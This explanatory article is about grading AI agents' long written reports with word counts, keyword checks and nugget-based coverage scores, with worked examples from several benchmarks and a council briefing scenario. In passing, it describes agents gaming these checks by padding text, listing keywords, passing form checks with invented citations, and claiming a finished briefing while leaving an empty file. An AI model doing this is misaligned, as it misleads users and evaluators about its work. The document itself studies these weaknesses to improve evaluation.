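# Grading AI Agents' Research and Writing with Word Counts, Keyword Coverage and Citation Checks

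## What is graded, and why evaluators start with simple checks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search and files. Companies and researchers now use agents to produce long pieces of writing, such as market scans, literature summaries, briefings for decisions and blog posts. To compare agents, or to check whether a new version has become worse, evaluators have to turn the writing into a score or a verdict. They have no answer key to grade it against, since two good briefings on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common. A poor briefing can also look a lot like a good one.

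Many evaluators start with what a few lines of code can measure, such as the length of the text, the presence of expected terms and the number of citations. A rule that code runs on the text alone is a surface check. It is often also a proxy measure, something easy to measure that evaluators score in place of the quality that matters. For example, they use length as a proxy for thoroughness, expected terms for coverage of the subject, and citations for evidence.

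### Tasks, trials, transcripts and reports

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for people who build agents, defines terms that fit this work. A task is one test, with fixed inputs and a statement of what counts as success. A trial is one attempt at the task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including tool calls, their results, intermediate reasoning and the final output. A grader scores some aspect of the agent's performance, and a task can have several. Anthropic has software graders in mind, but a person with a marking sheet is also a grader. The report is the long written output, whether the user asked for a research report, a briefing or an article.

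Evaluators need several trials because a model's output varies from run to run, so one good report is weak evidence about the agent that wrote it. In the guide's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³).

The guide also separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. An agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database has no reservation. Similarly, an agent can say it has written a complete, fully sourced briefing but leave an empty file. Anthropic generally prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. The transcript is still of some use in grading research, since it shows whether the agent opened a page that the report cites.

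*LifeSearch* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with graders) for agents that research practical questions from life and work. It grades seven aspects of a report: whether it follows the instructions, how much of the relevant information it covers, whether its facts are right, how good its evidence and citations are, how well it reasons, whether it settles the user's question, and how clearly it is presented. Experts wrote 4,014 pass/fail criteria for its tasks, about 20 per task. They marked each one as objective or subjective, and as something the user explicitly requested or something the request reasonably implied. A word count directly measures instruction following if the user named a length. Keyword and citation counts measure coverage and evidence only indirectly. None of these counts shows much about how well a report reasons or whether it settles the user's question.

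### Code, models and people as graders

Anthropic's guide describes three kinds of grader. Model graders, also called model judges, are language models that score or compare reports, often against a rubric, a list of criteria that may be weighted.

| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Matching strings and patterns, pass/fail tests, checks on files and tool calls | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; misses nuance |
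| Model | Scoring against a rubric, comparing two outputs, comparing with a reference answer | Flexible, works at scale, copes with free-form text | Varies between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
| Human | Expert review, spot checks, crowdsourced ratings | The standard for quality, and the means of calibrating model judges | Expensive and slow; experts are scarce |

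Brittle code-based checks can lower a score substantially. When Anthropic ran its model Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, it first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader penalized reasonable rounding, rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive set-up around the model, it scored 95%. The guide does not say how much of the gain came from fixing the rounding rule alone.

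Model judges have a different weakness. Tunguz, an investor who built a system to draft blog posts in a personal style, had a model judge score each round of drafts and used the scores to guide the next. Over 20 rounds of revision, the similarity score rose from 78.6% to a best of 81.7%, but ended at 75.4%. Tunguz blamed randomness in both the writing and the grading, but this single experiment cannot separate the two. Each post took about 60 model calls and cost about a dollar, which is trivial for one blog but adds up for a team that grades thousands of trials after every change to its agent.

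Human grading remains the reference point for automatic graders. RAND, the policy research institute, began working on automatic graders because expert grading is slow and expensive. It also found that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks, and that existing model judges are biased and disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields.

Anthropic advises using deterministic graders (ones that always return the same result for the same input) where possible, model graders where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. Several benchmarks for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that works with files, a browser and other tools, divide grading between code and models in different ways. *WildClawBench* (2026) uses rule-based checks for file existence, valid formats, numerical accuracy and the presence or absence of required patterns, and a model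 judge for narrative reports. In *ClawGym* (2026), code alone grades 156 of 200 tasks, and the other 44 also use a rubric for qualitative requirements. In *RealClawBench* (2026), code produces every leaderboard score across 281 cases, and a language model examines the scorers but does not affect the ranking.

This preference also affects which tasks people test. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing evaluations include too few "fuzzy" tasks, which have unclear goals or success that is hard to check. Research reports are fuzzy in both ways. A benchmark that includes only tasks that code can check will tend to leave reports out, or test only the parts that code can check.

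### Why reports are hard to grade

A grader can check the answer to a question such as a company's third-quarter revenue against a stored value. Some research benchmarks use only questions of this type. BrowseComp, for instance, has agents search the web for facts that are hard to find but easy to verify. A report has no single correct answer to check it against. Anthropic's guide points out that even the meaning of "comprehensive" and "well-sourced" depends on the report's purpose, because a market scan, an investigation before an acquisition and a scientific report need different standards.

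Scoring reports by how closely they match an expert's model answer penalizes a report that reaches the same conclusion through different evidence, or that leaves out a minor point to explain a major one properly. A second expert might also have written a different model answer, since specialists disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive. Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Few people could guarantee that two experts would agree on whether a briefing is thorough, so an evaluator has to measure how often they do.

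Facts also change after the evaluator writes the reference answer. If a government alters a subsidy in June, a grader using a reference answer from January will mark an up-to-date report wrong and an outdated one right. Longer reports are also harder to grade because they contain more statements that can be false. A grader that reads only the opening, or checks only a sample of claims, will miss some of them.

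Evaluators can remove some of this uncertainty by asking narrower questions. Anthropic suggests checking separately whether the retrieved sources support the report's claims, whether the report includes the key facts (those a good answer should state), and whether the sources are authoritative. Each of these questions is easier to answer than "is this good?", but they all still require a person or a model to understand the text.

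### What makes surface checks attractive

A script can count words without understanding the text, in a fraction of a second and at almost no cost, and it returns the same number every time. If the agent's developer disputes the result, the evaluator can show the count and the rule. A disagreement over a model judge's rating of "depth" can't be settled as quickly.

Surface checks also test whether agents follow instructions that users really give. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, a 2026 paper on training models to write, includes a benchmark of academic writing tasks with requested lengths from 20 to 2,100 words and a median of 1,000. Someone who needs a 20-word summary and receives 400 words has reason to complain, even if the 400 words are well written, because the word count directly measures something they asked for. When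 a task supplies a scientific paper to work from, however, the benchmark gives 31% of the rubric's weight to faithfulness to the evidence, which no count can measure.

Anthropic argues that the task description should make clear everything a grader checks. In its example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer's command line, some tests looked for a script at a location the task had never mentioned, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. A hidden minimum length, or an undisclosed list of terms that a briefing must contain, creates the same problem.

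### PinchBench, a working example

PinchBench illustrates these choices. Kilo Code, a company that sells access to several hundred AI models, built it to compare how well different models drive an OpenClaw agent. The benchmark's public page, *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, describes all 23 tasks in the first version. In one, the agent must write a structured blog post of about 500 words with proper formatting, clear arguments and examples. In another, it must list five real technology conferences with accurate names, dates, locations and web addresses. A third requires a stock-price report with the ticker symbol, price, date and market context, and a fourth requires a study of the companies competing to sell software that monitors the performance of business applications.

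PinchBench grades each task in one of three ways. For automated tasks, Python functions inspect the agent's files and transcript to check whether files exist, whether their content matches certain patterns and which tools the agent used. For judged tasks, the first version had Anthropic's Claude Opus score qualities such as completeness and appropriateness against a rubric with explicit score levels. Hybrid tasks use both methods, with code checking whatever it can verify, and how to weight the two is a separate design decision.

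According to PinchBench's instructions for contributors, each task file contains settings, the prompt, a description of the expected behaviour, the grading criteria and a Python grading function. Users in a hurry can run only the automatically graded tasks.

For the stock report, code can confirm that the file exists, that it contains the ticker, a date and a number formatted like a price, and that the agent called a web tool. A report with an invented price would pass the pattern check. To catch it, the grader needs the true price at the time of the trial. For the conference task, code can count five entries and five web addresses, but confirming that the conferences are real takes further checks. For the blog post, code can easily test word count and headings. A search for "for example" will find some examples and miss others, and a reader has to judge whether the arguments are clear.

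Another project's version of the grading code, OpenJarvis' *pinchbench*, reads the grading type from the task's record, then runs the embedded Python, calls the judge or does both. It returns a score, a breakdown and notes, so an evaluator can trace a low score to the check that failed. If it does not recognise the grading type, it returns a score of zero with a note about the unknown type. A misspelled label in a task file would therefore look the same in the average as a failure by the agent.

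Kilo Code's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* lists several faults of this sort in the first version of PinchBench. The leaderboard averaged scores over only the tasks each agent had completed, so an agent that ran one easy task and scored 100% outranked one that ran all 23 and scored 94.8%. Grading sometimes began before the transcript was complete and produced wrong scores without warning. Both were ordinary software errors that a better judge would not have fixed. The second version expanded the benchmark to 148 tasks, adjusted scores for the number of tasks run and made Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, the default judge.

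PinchBench is a modest test of research and writing. *AcademiClaw* (2026), which presents a harder benchmark of its own, rates PinchBench's tasks as assistant-level work that needs little specialist knowledge. A 500-word blog post is close to the best case for surface checks, because the instruction is explicit and the text is short enough to read in full.

### Proxes, trins and validity

The idea of grading writing by its measurable features is sixty years old. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist and former high school English teacher, published "The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer" in 1966. He called an essay's intrinsic qualities "trins" and the approximations of them that a computer could measure "proxes". For example, the number of words is a prox for fluency, and variation in word length is a prox for diction. Counts of prepositions and relative pronouns could stand in for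 sentence complexity.

Page's method, known as Project Essay Grade, starts with human grades for a set of essays. The program measures the proxes in each essay, and a statistical procedure called multiple regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human grades:

predicted grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a prox, such as the word count, and each b is the weight the procedure gives it. The computer applies the same weights to new essays that no person has graded. The weights reflect only correlation, so if good essays in the sample happen to contain more commas, commas raise a new essay's grade whether or not they improve the essay.

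In educational testing, validity means that a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A prox can correlate with quality and still fail to measure it. When pupils write against the clock, length can predict the grade because stronger writers may produce more text in the time allowed. A language model can add 500 words on request with almost no effort, so length is much weaker evidence of the quality of its report. An evaluator who wants to use a prox for agents therefore has to show that it tracks quality in agents' reports, and can't rely on a correlation found in classrooms.

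Even checks much stronger than a word count can pass work that reviewers would reject. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs each project's tests on the proposed fix. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review fixes that had passed this automated grader. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not have accepted many of these pull requests, or proposed code changes. METR had first removed stray debugging files so they would not count against the agents. These tests run the code, and there is no comparable test for a briefing.

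A scorer that checks only form has a worse problem, because it can score a well-formed fabrication as high as the truth. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined the scorers of nine benchmarks for this defect and found that only one, ComtradeBench, relied purely on form or on the agent's own account of its work. Most compared the submitted values with true ones. In a spot check on GAIA, a benchmark of questions with definite answers, the scorer accepted all five correct answers and all five with harmless formatting differences, and rejected all five plausible inventions. This is encouraging for benchmarks with known answers, although the test was small, with only five items per condition. For an open-ended report, the evaluator usually has no true value to compare with. Word counts, keyword matches and citation patterns then check only form, and an invented reference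 with a well-formed web address can satisfy them.

### Two briefings for a city council

In an invented example, a city council is considering whether to require heat pumps in new homes. A council officer asks for a briefing of about 1,500 words that cites at least eight sources. The evaluator also lists ten terms that a good briefing would probably contain, such as "installation cost" and "grid capacity". Two agents each submit a briefing.

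| | Requested or expected | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | About 1,500 | 1,750 | 1,100 |
| Expected terms present | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Citations | At least 8 | 12 | 7 |

Report A is 250 words (about 17%) over the requested length but does everything else on the list. Report B is 400 words (about 27%) too short, misses three terms and has one citation fewer than the officer's minimum. Two of those shortfalls break explicit instructions, so the evaluator is right to record them. Report B will look better than A under closer checks, although nearly anyone would send A to the council based on these figures alone.

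## Checking length by word count

The council officer asked for about 1,500 words, and the two agents wrote 1,750 and 1,100. Before scoring the reports on length, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a word and how far a report may be from the requested count.

### What to count

The simplest script splits the text at spaces and counts the pieces. It counts "heat-pump" as one word, "heat pump" as two, and a web address of any length as one. Agents often write in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables with symbols, and the script counts those symbols too. The table row "| Words | 1,750 |" has two words but is counted as five, so it is better to strip the formatting first.

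Splitting at spaces doesn't work for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted words in English and characters in Chinese in *LongWriter*, a study of how to get longer outputs from language models. They avoided counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, because models divide text differently. The same token limit could therefore mean a different length for each agent.

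Counting references can change the result more than any of this. Report A's 1,750 words and Report B's 1,100 cover only the body of each briefing. If each reference adds about 20 words, Report A's 12 citations would bring it to about 1,990 words, and Report B's seven would bring it to about 1,240. An evaluator that accepts 1,200 to 1,800 words would pass only Report A on body text. Including the references would make Report A too long and bring Report B within the range.

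Either rule is defensible if the evaluator states it in the task. For a briefing, I would leave out the reference list, since a limit that includes it penalizes an agent for citing more sources. Tables are less clear-cut, but it is safer to count their words, because the officer has to read them and an agent could get around a maximum by moving prose into table cells. The script can keep the visible text of links and drop the addresses.

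### Minimum, maximum or band

*Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024) sorts length instructions into four groups (about a given length, within a range, above a length and below a length) and scores compliance with each from 0 to 1. The user's wording usually determines which check to use. For example, "at least 1,000 words" calls for a minimum and "no more than 500 words" for a maximum. A 10,000-word report will pass if the check has only a minimum, as will an empty file if it has only a maximum.

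When an agent is told to write "about 1,500 words", the evaluator has to choose what range of lengths to accept. Allowing 20% either way gives 1,200 to 1,800 words. A wider range lets more responses pass, but if it is too wide, passing no longer shows that the agent followed the instruction.

A report can also meet the total word count and still be badly proportioned. An agent could write 1,300 of its 1,500 words about the history of heat pumps and 200 about the council's decision. *LongEval* (2025), a benchmark for long articles, calculates a length score for each section. Scoring sections this way only makes sense if the task or an agreed outline gives each one a length.

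### Turning the count into a score

A pass/fail rule gives 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. It is easy to explain, but with a band of 1,200 to 1,800 words, a report of 1,199 words scores 0 and one of 1,200 scores 1. A linear penalty avoids this jump by reducing the score in proportion to the shortfall, so a report below the band scores its word count divided by 1,200. Report A therefore scores 1.00, and Report B scores 1,100/1,200, or 0.92. The evaluator needs another rule for reports above 1,800 words, such as dividing 1,800 by the word count, which would give a 3,600-word report 0.50.

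With a cap, such as min(words/1,500, 1), the score rises with length up to a target, and words beyond the target neither raise nor lower it.

LongWriter's formula penalizes both directions. With L as the requested length and n as the actual length:

if n > L: score = 100 × max(0, 1 − (n/L − 1)/3)

if n ≤ L: score = 100 × max(0, 1 − (L/n − 1)/2)

A report of the requested length scores 100. One twice as long scores 67, and one half as long scores 50. The score reaches zero at four times the requested length or at a third of it. Bai and colleagues made the penalty steeper for short outputs because they thought these often cause more trouble than long ones. They describe the decline as linear, which is true of the ratios n/L and L/n. Measured in words, however, the penalty on a short report gets steeper as the report shrinks. An empty report makes the second line divide by zero, so the code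 must handle it separately. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) reused the formula and added an open-source version of LongWriter's benchmark to EvalScope, an evaluation framework.

A step function awards points in blocks. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks in 13 subjects, use one for counts of supported claims, supported citations and useful references:

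score = min(⌊max(N − 1, 0)/D⌋ + 1, 10)

N is the count, D is the size of each step, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. D is 15 for claims, 10 for citations and 4 for references. By this formula, a report with no supported claims scores 1 point, the same as a report with 15. The 16th claim brings a second point, and 136 claims bring the maximum of 10. DEER applies the formula only to items that have passed a check against their sources, not to words. An evaluator could use it to score length by setting D to 150 words.

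The table applies all five rules to the two briefings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Report A (1,750 words) | Report B (1,100 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, 1,200 to 1,800 words | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Full marks from 1,200 to 1,800, proportional penalty below | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Capped at 1,500 words | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| LongWriter's formula, 1,500 words requested | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Step function, 150-word steps | 1.00 | 0.80 |

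Depending on the rule, the same text of Report B scores anywhere from 0 to 0.92. The second rule seems the most reasonable for the council. The officer said "about", so Report A's length is acceptable, and Report B is only 100 words below the band.

### Length as an instruction and length as a proxy

When the user has asked for a length, a word count is the right way to check whether the agent followed that instruction, but it doesn't measure anything else. LongWriter's 2024 results show that length and quality scores can differ widely. Its benchmark set 120 writing tasks with explicit word counts and averaged a length score with a quality score from a model judge, which Bai and colleagues told to ignore length. On tasks that asked for 4,000 words or more, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.3 out of 100 for quality but 5.6 for length, because models at the time rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words.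 The average of the two scores is about 45, which is not an accurate measure of either length or quality.

Bai and colleagues then had the model plan each paragraph with its own word target and write the paragraphs in order. On the same long tasks, the length score rose to 86.8 and the quality score to 87.5. When the model wrote the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the earlier ones, quality fell to 80.9 but the length score rose slightly to 87.3, so an evaluator who looked only at length would have chosen the parallel method.

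If the user did not ask for a length, the word count is only a proxy for effort or depth, and it is better to record it but leave it out of the score. An agent can meet a 2,000-word minimum by saying everything twice. The record is still useful because a sudden drop from 2,000 words to 300 may mean that the agent crashed or saved the wrong file.

### Perelman's critique of essay scoring

The evidence that length drives scores goes back to automated grading of school essays. According to Jeon and Strube's *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (2021), the 2014 article "When 'the state of the art' is counting words", by MIT writing specialist Les Perelman, argues that essay-scoring systems rely on length and did well on the field's standard dataset because length and human scores were highly correlated there. Perelman's 2017 report *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*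 also disputes the claim that machines had matched human readers on this dataset. Five of its eight sets of writing consisted of paragraphs rather than essays, with average lengths of 99 to 173 words.

*Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, an earlier chapter by Perelman, reports the proportion of the variation in scores that length can predict, known as shared variance. It combines research reports from the College Board, which runs American admissions tests, with other data, including Perelman's own from MIT.

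| Time allowed | Variance in scores that length predicts |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| 1 hour | About 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

In a study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, the figure was 1.7%. These essays came from different students and different tests, so time may not explain the whole decline. Still, the pattern suggests that length predicts scores best when students write quickly about a subject they have not prepared. Agents' reports are closer to the untimed essays, since the agent can do research first and the user often names a length. Perelman also observes that when an assignment specifies a range, longer papers within it are usually no better than shorter ones, which supports giving every report within the range the same mark for length.

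The chapter also criticizes e-rater, the essay grader of the Educational Testing Service (ETS). E-rater measured "organization" by the number of elements such as main points and conclusions, and "development" by their average length in words. Multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay. Two ETS researchers found that they could replace both measures with a word count. A grader can therefore report several differently named scores that all mostly measure length. An evaluator can check for this by correlating each sub-score with the word count.

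Some developers of e-rater, an automated essay grader, acknowledged that a system using length alone could agree with human graders almost as well as humans agree with each other, and added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid". High agreement with human graders is therefore weak evidence that an automated grader is valid, unless its agreement is clearly higher than a word count's on the same texts.

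### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Model judges can be biased toward longer answers too. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 fairly simple instructions. For each one, the tested model and a baseline model write an answer, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge.

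The baseline model has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Dubois and colleagues changed only one line of its prompt and measured its win rate again. It fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they used a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

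probability of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term is the difference in general strength between the tested model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline, and that models differ in how they cope with them. The length term is:

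length = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

Here φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference for that model, and tanh is a function that levels off, so making a very long answer even longer adds little. The correction then has four steps:

1. Collect the judge's preferences for every model on all 805 instructions.
2. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together.
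3. For each model, fit its strength, its value of φ and its response to difficulty.
4. Set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms as fitted, recalculate the probability for each instruction and average the results.

Suppose the length term for one answer is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.4. The answer's predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%. This is the estimated probability that the judge would have preferred the answer if both had been equally long.

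After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The correction raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were fairly short, from 29.0% to 40.4%. It lowered the win rate of an open model, whose answers were nearly twice as long, from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect reference, because its voters may respond to style more than accuracy.

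The correction created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length. These answers had a win rate of 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

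Evaluators of research reports should be careful about copying this method. It needs a lot of data, and few report benchmarks have close to 805 tasks. It also assumes that the evaluator wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. If longer reports win because they cover costs that shorter ones miss, the length term will absorb some of that advantage and the correction will remove it.

### DEER's 800 reports

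DEER (Han et al.) found almost no link between length and score across 800 reports, 16 for each of the benchmark's 50 tasks. A model judge rated each report on five aspects of quality: how well it met the request, its analysis, structure, style and ethics. The Pearson correlation between word count and average score, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, was −0.02. The Spearman correlation was 0.10, which is very small, though statistically significant in a sample this large.

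An overall correlation near zero could occur even if longer reports did better on some tasks and worse on others, so Han and colleagues calculated a correlation for each task.

| Correlation between length and score | Tasks (Pearson) | Tasks (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 36 | 32 |
| 0.2 or above | 10 | 10 |

Each task had only 16 reports, so chance alone would put many correlations outside the middle range. The table is therefore little evidence that length helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

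DEER gave its judge much more guidance than AlpacaEval did, including 101 rubric items and a list of what experts expected from each report. That guidance may have reduced the influence of length on the judge's scores. But DEER also used a newer judge and a different kind of task, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show which change was responsible.

The analysis also leaves out DEER's step-function points for supported claims, citations and references. These points count toward the benchmark's full score, and they are the part that length is most likely to raise, because a longer report has room for more of all three.

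### Why a correlation is not enough

If longer reports score higher, the grader may be rewarding extra words, or the better reports may have needed more words to cover the subject. The correlation would look the same in both cases, but only the first is a fault in the grader.

A correlation near zero between length and score doesn't show that the grader ignores length either. If weaker agents tend to ramble and the judge gives them some credit for it, the two effects can cancel out. DEER's result is good evidence that long reports did not score higher overall, but it doesn't show how the judge would react to padding.

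AlpacaEval's prompt experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because Dubois and colleagues changed the length on purpose. But a model asked for more detail may also add useful information, so some of the rise in win rate from 50% to 64.3% may reflect better answers.

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator has to change the length and keep the content the same, as in RubricAtlas's padding test. The council could add 400 words of repetition to Report B and run the quality grader again. If the score goes up, the grader is rewarding length, and an agent trained on that score would probably learn to write longer reports.

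## Checking coverage by keywords and key facts

Report A contained all ten terms the council's evaluator expected, and Report B contained seven. A report's keyword coverage is the share of expected terms it contains, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.7. The evaluator uses this share as a proxy for whether each report tells the council what it needs to know.

### Building a keyword check

The evaluator first chooses the terms from the request or good earlier reports, or asks an expert. "Heat pump" would be a poor choice here, because every briefing on this question will contain it. "Grid capacity" is better, since a careless writer might leave it out.

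The script then has to match different forms of the same term. Converting everything to lower case lets "Grid capacity" at the start of a sentence match "grid capacity", but it also turns the country "US" into the word "us", so abbreviations need an exception. The script should match whole words, because a plain search for "heat" also finds "wheat". A stemmer, a program that cuts words down to a common root, lets "installed" and "installing" match "install", but it can also merge words with different meanings. The widely used Porter stemmer, for example, reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers".

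Next come synonyms. Each entry on the list can be a group of phrases, such as "grid capacity", "network capacity" and "spare capacity", and any one of them is enough. The script can also accept words that are close together, so that "the capacity of the local grid" counts. The score is then:

keyword coverage = entries found ÷ entries on the list

Each entry counts once, however often it appears. Otherwise an agent could make up for a missing topic by repeating another one.

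### What keyword matching gets wrong

Suppose the local electricity network can supply 300 more heat pumps before it needs an upgrade. The table shows the results of searching five possible sentences for "grid capacity".

| Sentence in the briefing | Keyword check | What a reader would find |
|---|---|---|
| "The local network can supply 300 more heat pumps before it needs a new substation." | Not found | The fact, in other words |
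| "Grid capacity is an important consideration." | Found | A topic with no information |
| "This briefing does not cover grid capacity." | Found | An admitted gap |
| "Grid capacity is unlimited." | Found | A false statement |
| "Keywords: installation cost, noise, grid capacity, insulation." | Found, with three other terms | A list with no content |

Fixing one of these errors often causes another. A longer list of synonyms catches more paraphrases, but it also lets more empty sentences earn credit. A rule that rejects a term near "no" or "not" would handle the third sentence, but would wrongly reject "There is no doubt that grid capacity will limit the scheme." Ignoring headings and lists would deny credit to the last example, but an agent could still earn it by turning the same list into a sentence.

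The errors also don't cancel out, because missed paraphrases lower the scores of reports that explain things in their own words, while the other errors raise the scores of reports that only name topics.

Keyword checks work well when the exact wording matters, as with the title of a law, a company's ticker symbol or a required disclaimer. A very low score is also a useful warning, because a briefing with none of the ten terms is probably empty or about the wrong subject.

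### Nuggets and the TREC formula

An evaluator can list the facts a good answer should state, rather than the words it should contain. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted this method in 2003 for questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot, in which an assessor read all the systems' responses and wrote a list of key facts, called "nuggets". Each nugget had to be specific enough for the assessor to mark it as present or absent in a response.

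The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good answer had to include them. TREC later used "okay" for the rest, which were worth including but not essential. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reproduces the list for "What is the Cassini space probe?" The list has 16 nuggets, eight of them vital. For example, the probe's seven-year journey is marked vital, and its radioisotope generators are marked okay.

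Recall is the share of vital nuggets that the response contains. It is a poor score on its own because a system could get full marks by returning every document it had. Evaluations usually balance recall with precision, which here would be the share of the response's facts that are on the list, but the assessors could not reliably count the facts in a response. Voorhees gives the example of "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could count as one fact or several.

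TREC used length instead. Each nugget found, vital or okay, earned the response an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

recall = vital nuggets found ÷ vital nuggets on the list

allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets found + okay nuggets found)

precision = 1 if length < allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

F is the final score, and β sets how much more recall matters than precision. TREC set β to 5 in 2003, found that this favored recall too heavily, and lowered it to 3 in 2004. An okay nugget doesn't raise recall, but it adds to the response's length allowance, so the response isn't penalized for including it. Once a response exceeds its allowance, precision is the allowance divided by the response's length.

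Lin and Demner-Fushman quote two passages about Cassini that systems returned. Together they contain three vital and two okay nuggets in about 400 characters. Recall is 3/8. The passages are within the 500-character allowance, so precision is 1, and F with β = 3 is 0.40. Adding 600 characters of irrelevant text would halve precision to 0.5 but lower F only to 0.38. The length penalty stopped systems from returning whole documents but did little to discourage ordinary padding.

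In the pilot, two assessors separately wrote lists and scored eight systems. Their rankings matched except for one pair of systems with almost equal scores. Individual judgements were less consistent. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes 13 pairs of submissions with identical answers to this type of question. In one pair, 12 of the 64 answers received different scores, although the same assessor was supposed to judge all the answers to a question. The average scores of the two submissions in a pair never differed by more than 0.012.

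### POURPRE and word overlap

TREC's assessors matched nuggets by meaning, so developers had to wait for the next evaluation to find out whether a change had helped. Lin and Demner-Fushman tried to replace the assessors with a word count they called POURPRE. It still needs a human-written list of nuggets, but automates the matching:

1. For each nugget, count how many of its words appear in each passage of the response.
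2. Take the passage with the most matches and divide by the number of words in the nugget.
3. Use these fractions in TREC's formula instead of yes-or-no judgements.

One Cassini passage mentions the probe's "seven year journey to Venus and Saturn", so the nugget "seven year journey" scores 3/3. The nugget "four year study mission" scores 1/4 because the passage contains "year", even though it does not mention the study mission. Lin and Demner-Fushman tried giving rare words such as "Huygens" more weight than common ones such as "year", but the plain count, averaged over questions, matched the human rankings better. Stemming had no consistent effect.

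Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The τ between POURPRE's ranking and the official one was 0.83 for 2004 and 0.88 for 2003. The 54 submissions in 2003 formed 1,431 pairs, and POURPRE put 81 of them in the opposite order from the official ranking. In each of those 81 pairs, the official scores differed by at most 0.061, less than the 0.1 that TREC considered necessary to be confident that one system was better.

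POURPRE also did better than ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries that counts the words and phrases shared with a reference text. Lin and Demner-Fushman joined all the nuggets into one reference text for ROUGE. ROUGE's τ was 0.79 for 2004 and 0.84 for 2003, even with common words removed.

These results probably overstate how well word overlap would work for agents' reports. The assessors wrote the nuggets after reading the systems' answers, and the wording was likely to match because most of the systems copied passages from news articles. A language model usually rewrites what it finds. The comparison also shows that POURPRE can rank systems, which is easier than deciding whether an answer contains a particular fact.

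Lin and Demner-Fushman also found that the results depended on which nuggets were labelled vital. They randomly reassigned the labels 1,000 times and recalculated the 2004 scores from the human judgements. One of the top two submissions came first in 511 trials and the other in 463. An evaluator can check whether a ranking depends on the labels by scoring the reports again with every fact counted as vital. If the ranking changes, there is reason to be cautious about it.

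### Asking a model whether each fact is stated

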